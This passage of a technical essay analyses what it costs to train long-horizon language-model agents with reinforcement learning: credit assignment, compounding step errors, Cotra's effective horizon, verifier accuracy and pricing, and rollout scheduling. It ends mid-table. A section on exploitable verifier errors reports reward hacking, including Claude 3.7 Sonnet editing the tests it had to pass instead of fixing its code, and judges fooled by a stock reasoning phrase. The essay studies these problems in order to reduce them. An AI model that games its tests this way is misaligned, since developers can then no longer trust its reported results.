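A Hacker News commenter called bogtog raised a different objection. An episode may contain 100 small decisions from a pool of 1,000 possible ones, and training makes each of those 100 slightly more or less likely. One bit about the episode thus becomes 100 insights of 0.01 bits, each in its own context. Bogtog thought that learning many small things across many examples should help the model generalise.

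Dividing the bit does not create more information, but a simplified calculation shows what the agent gains. Suppose a task involves 100 independent yes-or-no choices that all matter equally, and the agent picks either option equally often. If the agent succeeds about half the time, each choice can change the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, because the squares of the 100 effects cannot add up to more than 1 (100 × 0.1² = 1).

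Suppose each episode contains 100 yes-or-no choices. We can estimate the effect of one choice by comparing the episodes in which the agent chose yes with those in which it chose no. With n episodes, the random error in this comparison is about 1 ÷ √n. After 400 episodes, the error is about 5 points, so a 10-point effect is twice as large as the error. We can use the same 400 episodes to estimate the effects of the other 99 choices. Testing the choices one at a time, with 400 episodes each, would take 40,000 episodes.

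| Choices per episode | Largest possible effect of each | Episodes until the effect is twice the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 points | 40 |
| 100 | 10 points | 400 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 4,000 |

The commenter is therefore right that an agent can learn about many decisions at once. But if learning about one decision doesn't help with the others, ten times as many decisions require ten times as many episodes. Each episode is also about ten times as long, so the training takes about a hundred times as many agent-hours.

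Language-model agents have an additional difficulty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, trained agents on a simulated online shop, household tasks in a text-based world and web research. They point out that some steps change the weights much more than others, even though every step gets the same credit. For a model choosing among several actions, the average squared size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is

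1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of the actions)

This measure of a step's influence is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 when the model gives two actions equal probability, and 1 − (0.99² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.02 when it gives one of them a probability of 99 percent. The uncertain step therefore has about 25 times as much influence, whether or not it affected the result. The researchers reduced the influence of uncertain steps and report better results than with standard GRPO on all three kinds of task.

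### Small errors over many steps

The calculation above assumed that the agent succeeds about half the time. On longer tasks, the success rate tends to fall. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability r, and any single error ruins the task, it completes an n-step task with probability rⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task in about 37 percent of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

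| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, an episode of 100 steps provides 0.95 bits of information on average, and fewer than one in a thousand groups of 16 episodes contain no success. An episode of 500 steps takes five times as much work but provides only 0.06 bits, and 90 percent of groups contain no success.

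Small improvements in an agent's per-step reliability also compound. Raising reliability from 99 to 99.5 percent lifts the success rate on 100-step tasks from 37 to 61 percent, and on 500-step tasks from 0.7 to 8.2 percent, a twelvefold increase. Training on shorter tasks, where the agent succeeds often enough to learn, can therefore make long tasks trainable too.

The formula overstates the problem for agents that can correct their own errors. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9 percent right and repairs none. Either would complete 500 steps in 61 percent of attempts. Agents that check their work are therefore easier to train on long tasks, even if checking makes each episode somewhat longer. Some errors cannot be repaired, though, such as a payment to the wrong person.

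### Effective horizon length

The number of episodes a run needs depends on how quickly its designers can tell good changes from bad ones. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used this as the basis for forecasting when it would become affordable to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She defined the effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. *Beyond the Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, describes this as the earliest discussion of AI horizons that its writers know of.

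Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds. For a language model, as the French safety centre CeSIA explains, one subjective second is the time the model takes to process the three or four words that a person reads in a second. Her formula for the cost of training is

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length and P is the number of parameters in the model. K and α are constants, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. Each data point lasts for one effective horizon, so doubling H doubles the training computation.

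She considered a model trained to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. Judging how well it learns takes about an hour of play, so H is 3,600 seconds. She assumed 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and at least 3 billion parameters, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Such a model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion, data points of an hour each. (Her printed formula has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but her result fits 3 billion.) The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million. If a minute of play were enough to judge the model, the cost would be under $4 million.

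Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible for transformative AI, and called this her largest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into three classes. The table shows the weight she gave each class, as reported by CeSIA. She gave the remaining 35 percent to other ways of estimating training compute.

| Class | Median horizon | Median training computation (operations) | Weight |
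|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | about 1 year | 10³⁸ | 20% |

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the episode. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but Cotra notes that OpenAI's agent learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its skill in quick fights made up for mediocre strategy. She also imagines an agent that has to learn how to walk and in which direction. It sees the effect of each movement after one step, but the effect of its direction only after 10,000. Walking is complicated, though, while there is very little to learn about the direction. If 999 of every 1,000 data points concern walking, the average horizon is (999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) ÷ 1,000, or about 11 steps.

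The effective horizon depends on how much of a task an agent can learn from quick feedback. Cotra considered timescales from one second to 32 years, each ten times as long as the one before. If 80 percent of the data can go to the shortest timescale, 80 percent of the rest to the next, and so on, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20 percent, it is 4.4 years. Nobody has measured this share, and lowering it from 80 to 20 percent multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

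She described one view in which next-token prediction would teach a model most of what it needs, leaving very little further training for long tasks. Today's agents start from a pre-trained model, so they fit this view better than one in which an agent learns everything from years-long episodes. The overall accuracy of her forecast is weak evidence about H, because other inputs were wrong too. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts a later comparison in which she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective computation.

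### A toy task with an adjustable horizon

Hilton and colleagues tested part of Cotra's idea in an experiment that let them vary only the horizon. A network sees a handwritten digit, names it and immediately receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next digit is random. The researchers made the problem artificially harder by making the training program also credit each reward to earlier answers. The horizon h sets roughly how far back the credit reaches, and they varied it from 1 to 256.

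With h = 1, only the answer that earned the reward gets the credit. With h = 100, many earlier answers share it, although they had nothing to do with it. Hilton and colleagues showed that the variance of the gradient then has the approximate form

variance = A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

A is the noise in the task itself, and B × (h + 1/h − 2) is the noise from misplaced credit, which vanishes at h = 1. More variance requires proportionally larger batches. They therefore expected the number of digits the network needs to follow a straight line that does not start at zero:

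samples needed = a + b × h

In a made-up example with a = 100,000 and b = 1,000, the network needs 101,000 samples at a horizon of h = 1 and 200,000 at h = 100, so making the horizon 100 times longer only roughly doubles the number of samples. At h = 1,000, it needs 1.1 million, and beyond that the number grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

The researchers counted how many digits networks of different sizes needed to train on to reach 99 percent accuracy, and the counts mostly followed such a line. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons, where the number of digits needed at first fell as the horizon grew. The researchers suspect that some of their training settings were not ideal there.

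They also looked at how the horizon affects the best size for a model, which follows the relation

best model size = coefficient × computation^exponent

A longer horizon mainly changed the coefficient, so models of every size needed more computation by about the same factor. The measured exponent also fell somewhat at long horizons, which would mean a worse penalty for larger models, but the researchers attribute the drop to larger models not having trained for long enough. They do not consider their exponents precise enough for firm conclusions.

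The coefficient varied widely between tasks. A model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-on-one version of Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1. Hilton and colleagues think a longer horizon could explain much of the difference, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### More steps or more episodes

The digit experiment measures data in single interactions, while a training run for agents uses whole episodes. Neither Cotra's formula nor the digit experiment implies that a longer horizon requires more episodes. In the formula, the number of data points stays the same and each takes more compute. In the experiment, a horizon ten times as long requires at most about ten times as many digits, so the number of horizon-length stretches stays about the same or falls.

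This differs from the 100 yes-or-no choices, where the number of episodes grew with their length, because the digits all exercise the same skill. An episode with ten times as many digits has ten times as much noise, but it also contains ten times as many examples to learn from. If every choice is a separate lesson, only the noise grows. In simplified form, making a task ten times as long has these effects:

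| Kind of task | Episodes needed | Agent-hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every step uses the same skill, and the score counts the correct steps | about the same | about 10 times |
| Every step is a separate lesson of equal weight | about 10 times | about 100 times |
| Any error fails the episode | exponential growth, unless the agent becomes more reliable | even faster growth |

Real tasks mix all three. An agent that enters 200 invoices repeats one skill, but an agent that sets up a company's accounts must make many different decisions. Choosing the wrong currency at the start may spoil all the later work.

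### A proof that length hardly matters

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, described a method for finding a nearly optimal strategy in which the number of episodes needed grows only with powers of the logarithm of their length. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies their upper limit on the number of episodes needed by less than eight. This disproved a 2018 conjecture by Jiang and Agarwal that the number must grow at least in proportion to some power of the length.

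The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and actions, and a total reward between 0 and 1 per episode. It starts with a list of candidate strategies that is certain to contain a nearly optimal one. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of its size.

The method then evaluates strategies using recorded results instead of trying each one in the real environment. Whenever the agent takes an action in some state, the program records what happened. To evaluate a new strategy, it looks up a recorded result for the first state and action, moves to the state that followed, looks up an unused result there, and continues to the end. It runs a new episode only if the records are likely to run out. Evaluating a strategy over a long episode uses many records, but running a long episode also adds many, which makes up for the greater length.

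Even in this setting, the result covers only the number of episodes, not how long each one takes to run. An episode with 100 times as many steps still takes about 100 times as long.

The assumption about states is the main obstacle for language-model agents. The limit that Wang, Du and colleagues proved grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of actions. A desktop with only 100 independent on-off settings has about 10³⁰ states. A language model's actions also depend on everything it has read and written since the start of the episode, so two long episodes almost never pass through the same state, and the program cannot reuse its records. The assumption about the reward does fit pass-or-fail training exactly.

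The digit experiment differs from agent work in other ways. The network's answer doesn't affect which digit comes next, whereas an agent that deletes a file must then work without it. The network also gets a reward after every answer and never has to search for a strategy that earns one. Hilton and colleagues say they left out this difficulty and know of no realistic tasks in which the part of the required training that grows with the horizon is the largest. Both studies start with an untrained learner, which makes the problem harder than it is for a pre-trained model.

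Wang, Liu and colleagues tested actual language-model agents, but they compared training methods and did not vary task length. Comparing their shopping and research tasks would not isolate the effect of length, since they also differ in required skills and success rates. A cleaner experiment would train one agent on episodes of 10 invoices and another on episodes of 100, set the pass marks so that both start with the same success rate, and count the episodes each needs to reach the same accuracy per invoice. Repeating it with tasks in which every step requires a different decision would show how much of the growth in episodes needed comes from length alone.

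## What it costs to check a finished episode

The calculations so far assumed that every score is correct, but verifiers accept some failed episodes (false positives) and reject some successful ones (false negatives). Spending more on each check lets a developer score a wider range of work, but some errors remain. Both kinds of error increase the number of episodes a run needs.

### Unit tests

A unit test passes or fails, usually within seconds and at almost no cost. Checking a computer's final state works in much the same way.

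Tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in the Python plotting library seaborn, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve. The test covered only data in which both x and y had missing values, so an incorrect patch from one of IBM's agents passed.

Estimates of how often incorrect patches pass the tests depend on how thoroughly researchers check. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 15.7 percent of the patches that had passed those tests were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated plausible but incorrect patches and added tests to catch them, which strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents.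 Incorrect patches pass less often when the task is simpler. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), where the agent starts from a nearly correct program, reviewers rejected only 4 of 216 patches that had passed the tests but differed from the reference solution.

These figures are shares of the accepted patches. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass, can be much higher. In Yu and colleagues' study, the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent under the stronger tests. If the stronger tests are right and the original ones rejected no correct patches, 37.8 percent of the agent's patches were wrong and 16.6 percent were wrong but passed the original tests, which therefore accepted 44 percent of the wrong patches.

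Simple checks also reject correct work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of mathematics training in which over 38 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Such a checker may reject 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3.

Developers can repair tests once they know what the tests miss. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two families of language models to look for faults in patches that had passed. The researchers confirmed faults with counterexamples, inputs on which a patch misbehaves, and turned these into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. This process is still uncertain. When two of the researchers examined 15 of the supposedly faulty patches, one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12.

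### Running what the agent built

Some work has to run for longer before anyone can score it. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. When an agent finishes, the benchmark copies the agent's files to a new virtual machine and runs them from a clean start. The grader can then tell results the code produces from numbers the agent wrote into a file.

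The researchers allowed 12 hours to run the agents' scripts, but the scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. These agents, from early 2025, completed little of the work, so better replications may take longer to run.

Grading code without running it saves money but changes what the score measures. A reduced version of PaperBench grades only the source code, which cuts the grading cost by about 85 percent. Its scores were only weakly related to those on the full version, with a correlation of 0.48 for OpenAI's o1.

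### Judge models with a rubric

A rubric divides a large piece of work into requirements that a grader can mark as met or not met. PaperBench has 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper. For each one, a judge model reads the paper, the relevant part of the rubric and the most relevant files, then returns 1 or 0 with an explanation. The final score is a weighted average of these grades.

Starace and colleagues compared several judges' grades with human grades on five partial replications. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted requirements that are actually met with the share of met requirements that the judge accepts. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.

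| Judge model | Cost per paper | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

A 12-hour attempt by an o1 agent cost about $400. Grading it with o3-mini added 17 percent to that cost, while grading with o1 would have tripled the total for almost no gain in accuracy. The o3-mini judge scored highest on requirements about results (0.94) and lowest on whether the source code was correct (0.72), so running the agent's code also helped the judge.

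Most of the cost comes from reading. The judge processed about 50 million tokens per paper, or 120,000 per requirement. In a preliminary test, merging the finer requirements into larger groups cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the score of one submission, but the merged rubric performed poorly in other cases.

Judging shorter work is much cheaper. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending $130 on 5,586 judgments of individual criteria in research reports, or about 2.3 cents each. Gemini 3 Flash cost about a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave higher scores, but nobody established whose scores were more accurate. Judging the whole rubric in one request can also save money. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), this cost $1.01 with a model called Luna, compared with $1.84 for separate requests. A discount on repeated text narrowed the gap; without it, the costs would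 have been $1.46 and $3.45.

Newer judges can be quite accurate on written work. *Idea2Plan* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.937 for GPT-5 as a judge of research plans, although all the models tested were more often too lenient than too strict. Plans are easier to grade than replications because there is nothing to run.

Grading an episode can take longer than running it. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), agents finished simple programming tasks in 25 to 41 seconds, and three judge models then took 128 to 178 seconds to grade each result.

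### Agents that inspect the work

An agent judge can open files, run programs and follow up on what it finds before it gives a verdict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which such a judge agreed with experts about 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a simple judge model. The agent judge took 2 hours to do work that had taken people 86 hours. A later survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), compared five agent judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

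In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent judge on 101 tasks that each require an agent to build a financial spreadsheet from scratch. The hardest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. Fixed rules check 20 of the 129 criteria, including whether the answers are correct. The judge, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the rest, such as whether the row labels are clear.

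Experts graded 12 attempts, and the judge matched 96.4 percent of their 1,152 verdicts. It marked as violated 1.8 percent of the criteria the attempts satisfied, and marked as satisfied 11.1 percent of the criteria they violated. It had missed only 3.4 percent of the flaws researchers planted in correct spreadsheets, so a test on planted flaws would have understated its errors on real work.

The judge's small error rate on each criterion compounds over a long rubric. If a spreadsheet had to satisfy all 109 criteria, a perfect one would pass only about 14 percent of the time (0.982¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.14). Poeltl and colleagues therefore tolerate a few violations, which raises the pass rate for perfect spreadsheets to about 95 percent but also lets some flawed ones through.

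Agent judges match people more closely on some tasks than on others. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), agents' scores differed from people's by 0.188 on average, slightly less than people's scores differed from one another (0.201). Agents did worse in *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), where they rated code that converts neuroscience data. Their ratings correlated with a human expert's at about 0.25, or 0.50 if they could see a reference solution. Two human experts' ratings correlated at 0.61.

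### Human experts

Experts can assess work for which nobody has written a test or rubric, but they are slow. Starace and colleagues found that grading one replication could take an expert tens of hours. For their cost comparison, they assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200, three times the cost of the o1 agent's attempt. Grading a batch of 512 such episodes for a single model update would take 6,144 hours, a week's work for about 150 experts.

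Experts also disagree. The two annotators in *Idea2Plan* gave different answers to 11.6 percent of the yes-or-no questions about the plans, and a third person had to decide.

Developers can save expert time by having experts write rubrics that judge models then apply. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that AI laboratories recruit people with science doctorates for this work, and that OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for a health benchmark. The saving depends on how often a developer reuses each task. A PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours to write. If a rubric takes 50 hours and the developer uses it for 16 attempts, the expert time is still about three hours per attempt. With 64 attempts in each of five runs, it falls to about nine minutes.

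### Outcomes in the world

Sometimes only a later event can show whether the work was good. Observing that event may take little effort, as with the subscription renewals in the earlier example, but a run that waits a year for each batch of outcomes makes only one update a year. Patel and AJ point out that biological and industrial processes limit how fast anyone can test a result. An agent that controls a furnace's temperature gets feedback fairly quickly, while other experiments take much longer.

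The outcome measures what the developer cares about, but it also depends on things the agent does not control. For example, subscribers may cancel because a competitor lowers its price. The developer therefore needs more episodes to separate good decisions from luck, and each one is slow to check.

### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that how easily developers can train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By his definition, a task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

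- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the score closely follows the quality of the solution;
- the score can rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei argues that these properties allow many updates, each with a strong signal. A sudoku has most of them, since it takes a long time to solve but moments to check. By contrast, a diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to propose but would take years to verify. Developers can also make a task easier to verify in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests.

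As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, so AI's success on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how much harder it would be to train AI on such tasks. The essay also does not measure the proportional relationship.

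A Kaggle contest is a useful test of the rule because the agent may need hours to produce predictions that a program can score and rank in seconds. The fast scoring and ranking give the contest all five of Wei's properties, but with 12-hour episodes, the invented run of 50 updates takes 25 days even if checking is instant. Wei's list omits the time needed for an attempt, although his explanation depends on it, because a run can make many updates only if attempts and checks are both fast.

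Replicating a research paper takes 12 hours to attempt and 12 hours for an expert to grade, so the 50 updates would take 50 days, even if 512 experts graded each batch at once. At $1,600 per episode, the run's 25,600 episodes would cost $41 million. The o3-mini judge would reduce that to about $12 million. Even an instant and perfect judge could only halve the duration, because the attempts alone would take 25 days.

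### The price of random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a failed episode with probability a and rejects a successful one with probability b. A success then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a failure earns a. The difference between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If a verifier gives a reward of 1 to episodes it accepts and 0 to those it rejects, the average reward for successful episodes is 1 higher than for failed ones when the verifier is perfect. If it wrongly rejects 10 percent of successes and wrongly accepts 10 percent of failures, the difference shrinks to 0.8. When the agent succeeds half the time, the verifier still accepts half the episodes, so the rewards vary as much as before. The signal is 0.8 times as strong with the same noise, so the developer needs 1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many episodes for an equally reliable update.

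At other success rates, the errors also change how much the rewards vary. If p is the true success rate and q = (1 − a − b) × p + a is the share of episodes the verifier accepts, then approximately

extra episodes factor = q(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − p) × (1 − a − b)²]

| True success rate | Failures accepted (a) | Successes rejected (b) | Accepted episodes that are failures | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
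| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 2.6 times |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 84% | 8.2 times |
| 2% | 10% | 1% | 83% | 6.7 times |
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 35% | 1.7 times |

False positives are especially harmful on tasks that the agent rarely completes. If 20 of 1,000 episodes succeed, a verifier that misjudges 10 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures accepts 18 successes and 98 failures. Long tasks often start with success rates this low.

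A developer who knows the error rates can correct the rewards. Cai and colleagues subtract a from each reward and divide by 1 − a − b, where a is the share of wrong episodes that the checker accepts and b is the share of correct ones that it rejects. If both rates are 10 percent, an accepted episode counts as 1.125 and a rejected one as −0.125, which gives the right reward on average. Standard GRPO would cancel this correction when it compares each reward with the rest of the group, so they use the corrected rewards directly in the update. The correction requires both error rates, and the division magnifies noise when errors are frequent. They therefore also tested a method that weights accepted and rejected answers differently, which avoids the division and requires only b. Both methods improved the results of small models on mathematics problems, but neither identifies which verdicts were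 wrong.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that verifier errors mainly slow learning as long as the verifier is more likely to accept a success than a failure. If it is more likely to accept a failure, training favours wrong answers.

### Errors that training exploits

The calculation assumes that checking errors are random. If they are, a faulty method earns a reward on only some attempts, so on average it earns less than a correct one. But a weak unit test accepts the same faulty program every time, so training rewards that program as much as a correct one.

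*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier claims that models learn well even when 40 percent of rewards are wrong. One experiment behind those claims flipped rewards at random, but a rule-based verifier's errors aren't random. Another used answer keys that were meant to be wrong but contained correct answers. When the answer keys were actually wrong, two techniques intended to stabilise training did no better than ordinary GRPO.

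Longer tasks give the agent more to gain from shortcuts that the verifier wrongly accepts. Suppose a correct solution takes 100 steps and such a shortcut takes 10. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any error ruins the attempt, it earns a reward in 37 percent of attempts at the correct solution and 90 percent of attempts at the shortcut. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so training will favour the shortcut once the agent has found it. If the agent tries the shortcut only once in 1,000 attempts at first, a review before training will probably miss it. The verifier's error rate can therefore rise during training even though the verifier stays the same.

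Patel and AJ report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes changed the tests it was supposed to pass instead of fixing its program. Anthropic significantly reduced this in Claude 4 by improving the training environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring for the behaviour. Judge models accepted 35 to 67 percent of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase suggesting careful reasoning, according to studies cited by Cai and colleagues.

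Weak tests do not always lead a model to exploit them more and more during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that in training on test suites with naturally occurring gaps, the share of passing answers that were wrong did not grow. But close to half of the reward given because of these gaps went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify without running any code, a pattern that an average over all tasks would have hidden.

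One precaution is to use different judges for training and evaluation. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to replicate papers and used a cheaper open model as the training judge, partly so that the agent would not learn to exploit PaperBench's official judge. This helps only if the two judges have different weaknesses. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, judges given a reference solution agreed more closely with each other (0.73) than with the human expert (0.50), which suggests that they shared some errors.

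### Few accurate checks or many cheap ones

Whether a more accurate check is worth its price depends on the success rate. Suppose again that a two-hour episode costs $8 and an expert review costs $25. A judge model costs 30 cents, but it passes 10 percent of failed episodes and fails 10 percent of successful ones. The table shows what it costs to get as much signal as one correctly scored episode provides, assuming that the expert is always right and the judge's errors are random.

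| Method | 50% success | 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model only | $13 | $68 |
| Expert reviews every episode | $33 | $33 |
| Expert reviews only what the judge accepts | $25 | $12 |

At a 50 percent success rate, the developer should accept the judge's errors and run more episodes. Below about 5 percent, having an expert review every episode is cheaper than relying on the judge. At 2 percent, having the expert review only the episodes that the judge accepts, which are less than 12 percent of the total, is better still. This review would also catch shortcuts that fool the judge.

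Combining several cheap judges involves a similar choice. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three models graded 435 proofs for $2.74 in total, or 0.6 cents per proof. According to expert grades, 21.6 percent of the proofs were good enough to pass. The published results imply the following error rates, and the formula above gives the number of episodes needed:

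| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Episodes needed at 21.6% success | Episodes needed at 2% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges agree | 6.1% | 18.1% | 1.8 times | 6.3 times |
| All three agree | 2.1% | 41.5% | 2.3 times | 4.9 times |

The stricter rule rejects many correct proofs, so it is worse at the higher success rate, though it is better at the lower one. This comparison assumes that the judges' error rates don't change with the success rate. Neither rule catches a mistake that all three judges make.

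Developers can also use cheap checks to assign rewards and have experts review a few episodes to find flaws in those checks. If 5 percent of accepted episodes use the same shortcut, a random sample of 50 accepted episodes has a 92 percent chance of including at least one that uses it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the reviewers spot it, the developers can fix the test or rubric for all later episodes.

Even this takes a lot of reviewers' time when episodes are long. Fifty reviews take 25 hours at half an hour each, but 600 hours at 12 hours each, and the developer has to repeat them as the agent finds new shortcuts. The reviewer also has to understand how the parts of the work fit together. One task in *MBABench-2.0* is a financial model that covers 3,653 days, where an early mistake in the cash balance affects every later day. A developer can add chips to run more episodes or more judge models, but qualified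 reviewers are scarce and each can examine only one piece of work at a time.

Experts can save time by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts instead of whole episodes. An expert who already knows the paper can check an individual requirement in PaperBench in less than 15 minutes, so checking 50 would take less than 12.5 hours.

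## Running many long episodes at once

The calendar formula assumes all episodes in a batch take equally long. In practice, some end much earlier than others, and the machines that ran them sit idle until the slowest episode finishes.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this at Alibaba in *QWENGYRE*, using tasks in which an agent builds a whole software project from a written description. A 122-billion-parameter model's episodes lasted 1.93 hours on average. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and the slowest attempt took 2.96 hours on average. Computing a group-relative advantage requires all 16 rewards, so a finished episode waited about an hour, on average, for the slowest one in its group.

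The wait for a whole batch is longer. Each update used 32 tasks, and for 9.5 percent of tasks the slowest attempt took at least four hours. If the tasks are independent, about 96 percent of batches contain at least one such task (1 − 0.905³² ≈ 0.96). If each episode keeps its own place on a machine until the batch finishes, the average episode in these batches runs for less than two of the four or more hours, which wastes over half of the capacity for running agents.

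In the runs that *Libra* (2026) analyses, failed episodes tended to be the longest, so a training run often waits longest for attempts that receive no reward. It cannot simply drop them, because the comparison within a group needs both failures and successes.

### Three ways to divide the machines

In the simplest design, all machines alternate between running agents and training. They run agents until the last episode ends, compute one or more updates, and then start new episodes with the new weights. Every machine is used in both phases, but most are idle while the last few agents finish.

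A second design permanently splits the machines into two pools. One runs agents continuously, and the other computes an update whenever enough groups are complete. Engineers call this asynchronous training because other episodes continue during the update. *Relax* (2026) reports that AReaL, an early asynchronous system from 2025, made training up to 2.77 times as fast.

When machines are permanently split between acting and training, those in one pool cannot take on work from the other. Acting usually needs far more machines. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks in which acting took 81.8 percent of the run's time, even though it had four times as many chips as training. But moving machines to the acting pool does not always help. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues assigned 24 of their 32 servers to acting instead of 16, the run became 8 percent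 slower. Episodes tended to finish in bunches, and the smaller training pool took longer to process each bunch. This delayed the new weights and the episodes that were waiting for them.

QwenGyre, Alibaba's system, uses a third design, which reassigns machines as work finishes. In the main experiment, it divides the 32 servers into eight blocks of four:

1. All eight blocks run agents. Each block can serve 144 episodes at once, so together they can serve 1,152.
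2. As episodes end, fewer agents need serving. When at most 1,008 episodes remain, seven blocks can handle them all. The eighth switches to training if enough tasks have a complete set of scored attempts.
3. This block begins an update with the tasks that are ready. Other blocks join the same update as more episodes end.
4. After three updates, the training blocks go back to running agents, and all blocks receive the new weights.

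The system has to do this without interrupting agents that are still working. The agents run inside an unmodified version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Alibaba cannot pause and resume mid-task. So when a block switches to training, the system sends its agents' next requests to another block, while their files and running programs stay where they are. A switch takes about 9 seconds in one direction and 3 in the other.

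Wang, Zhou and colleagues timed 12 updates under several designs, all with 32 servers:

| Design | Hours for 12 updates |
|---|---|
| Permanent split, 8 training and 24 acting | 27.0 |
| Permanent split, 16 training and 16 acting | 25.1 |
| All servers alternate | 23.2 |
| Permanent split (16 and 16), training starts before the batch is complete | 22.2 |
| 28 servers alternate and 4 always act, training starts early | 19.2 |
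| Eight blocks switch separately, training starts early | 16.1 |

The second-fastest design achieves more than half of QwenGyre's gain over plain alternation. Much of the benefit therefore comes from starting to train early and keeping a few servers available for slow agents.

### Staleness and the calendar

Most of these designs train on episodes that began before the latest update. Staleness is the number of policy updates between the start of an episode and its use in training. If an episode starts with version 10 of the policy, and the training program uses it to turn version 12 into version 13, its staleness is 2.

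Suppose a run accepts episodes with a staleness of up to d and makes its updates at even intervals. An episode that starts as soon as version 10 appears must be ready for the update that turns version 10 + d into version 11 + d. It therefore has d + 1 intervals in which to finish, and the calendar formula becomes roughly

minimum duration = number of updates × (episode time + checking time) ÷ (d + 1)

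The run also has to wait for its first episodes, and each update has to fit into the shorter interval. *VenusRL* (2026) describes the same limit in terms of work in progress, where a maximum staleness of d allows about d + 1 batches at once.

For the invented run of 50 updates with 512 episodes each, the savings are large:

| Maximum staleness | Agents at once | Minimum duration, 2-hour episodes | Minimum duration, 12-hour episodes |
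|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 100 hours | 25 days |
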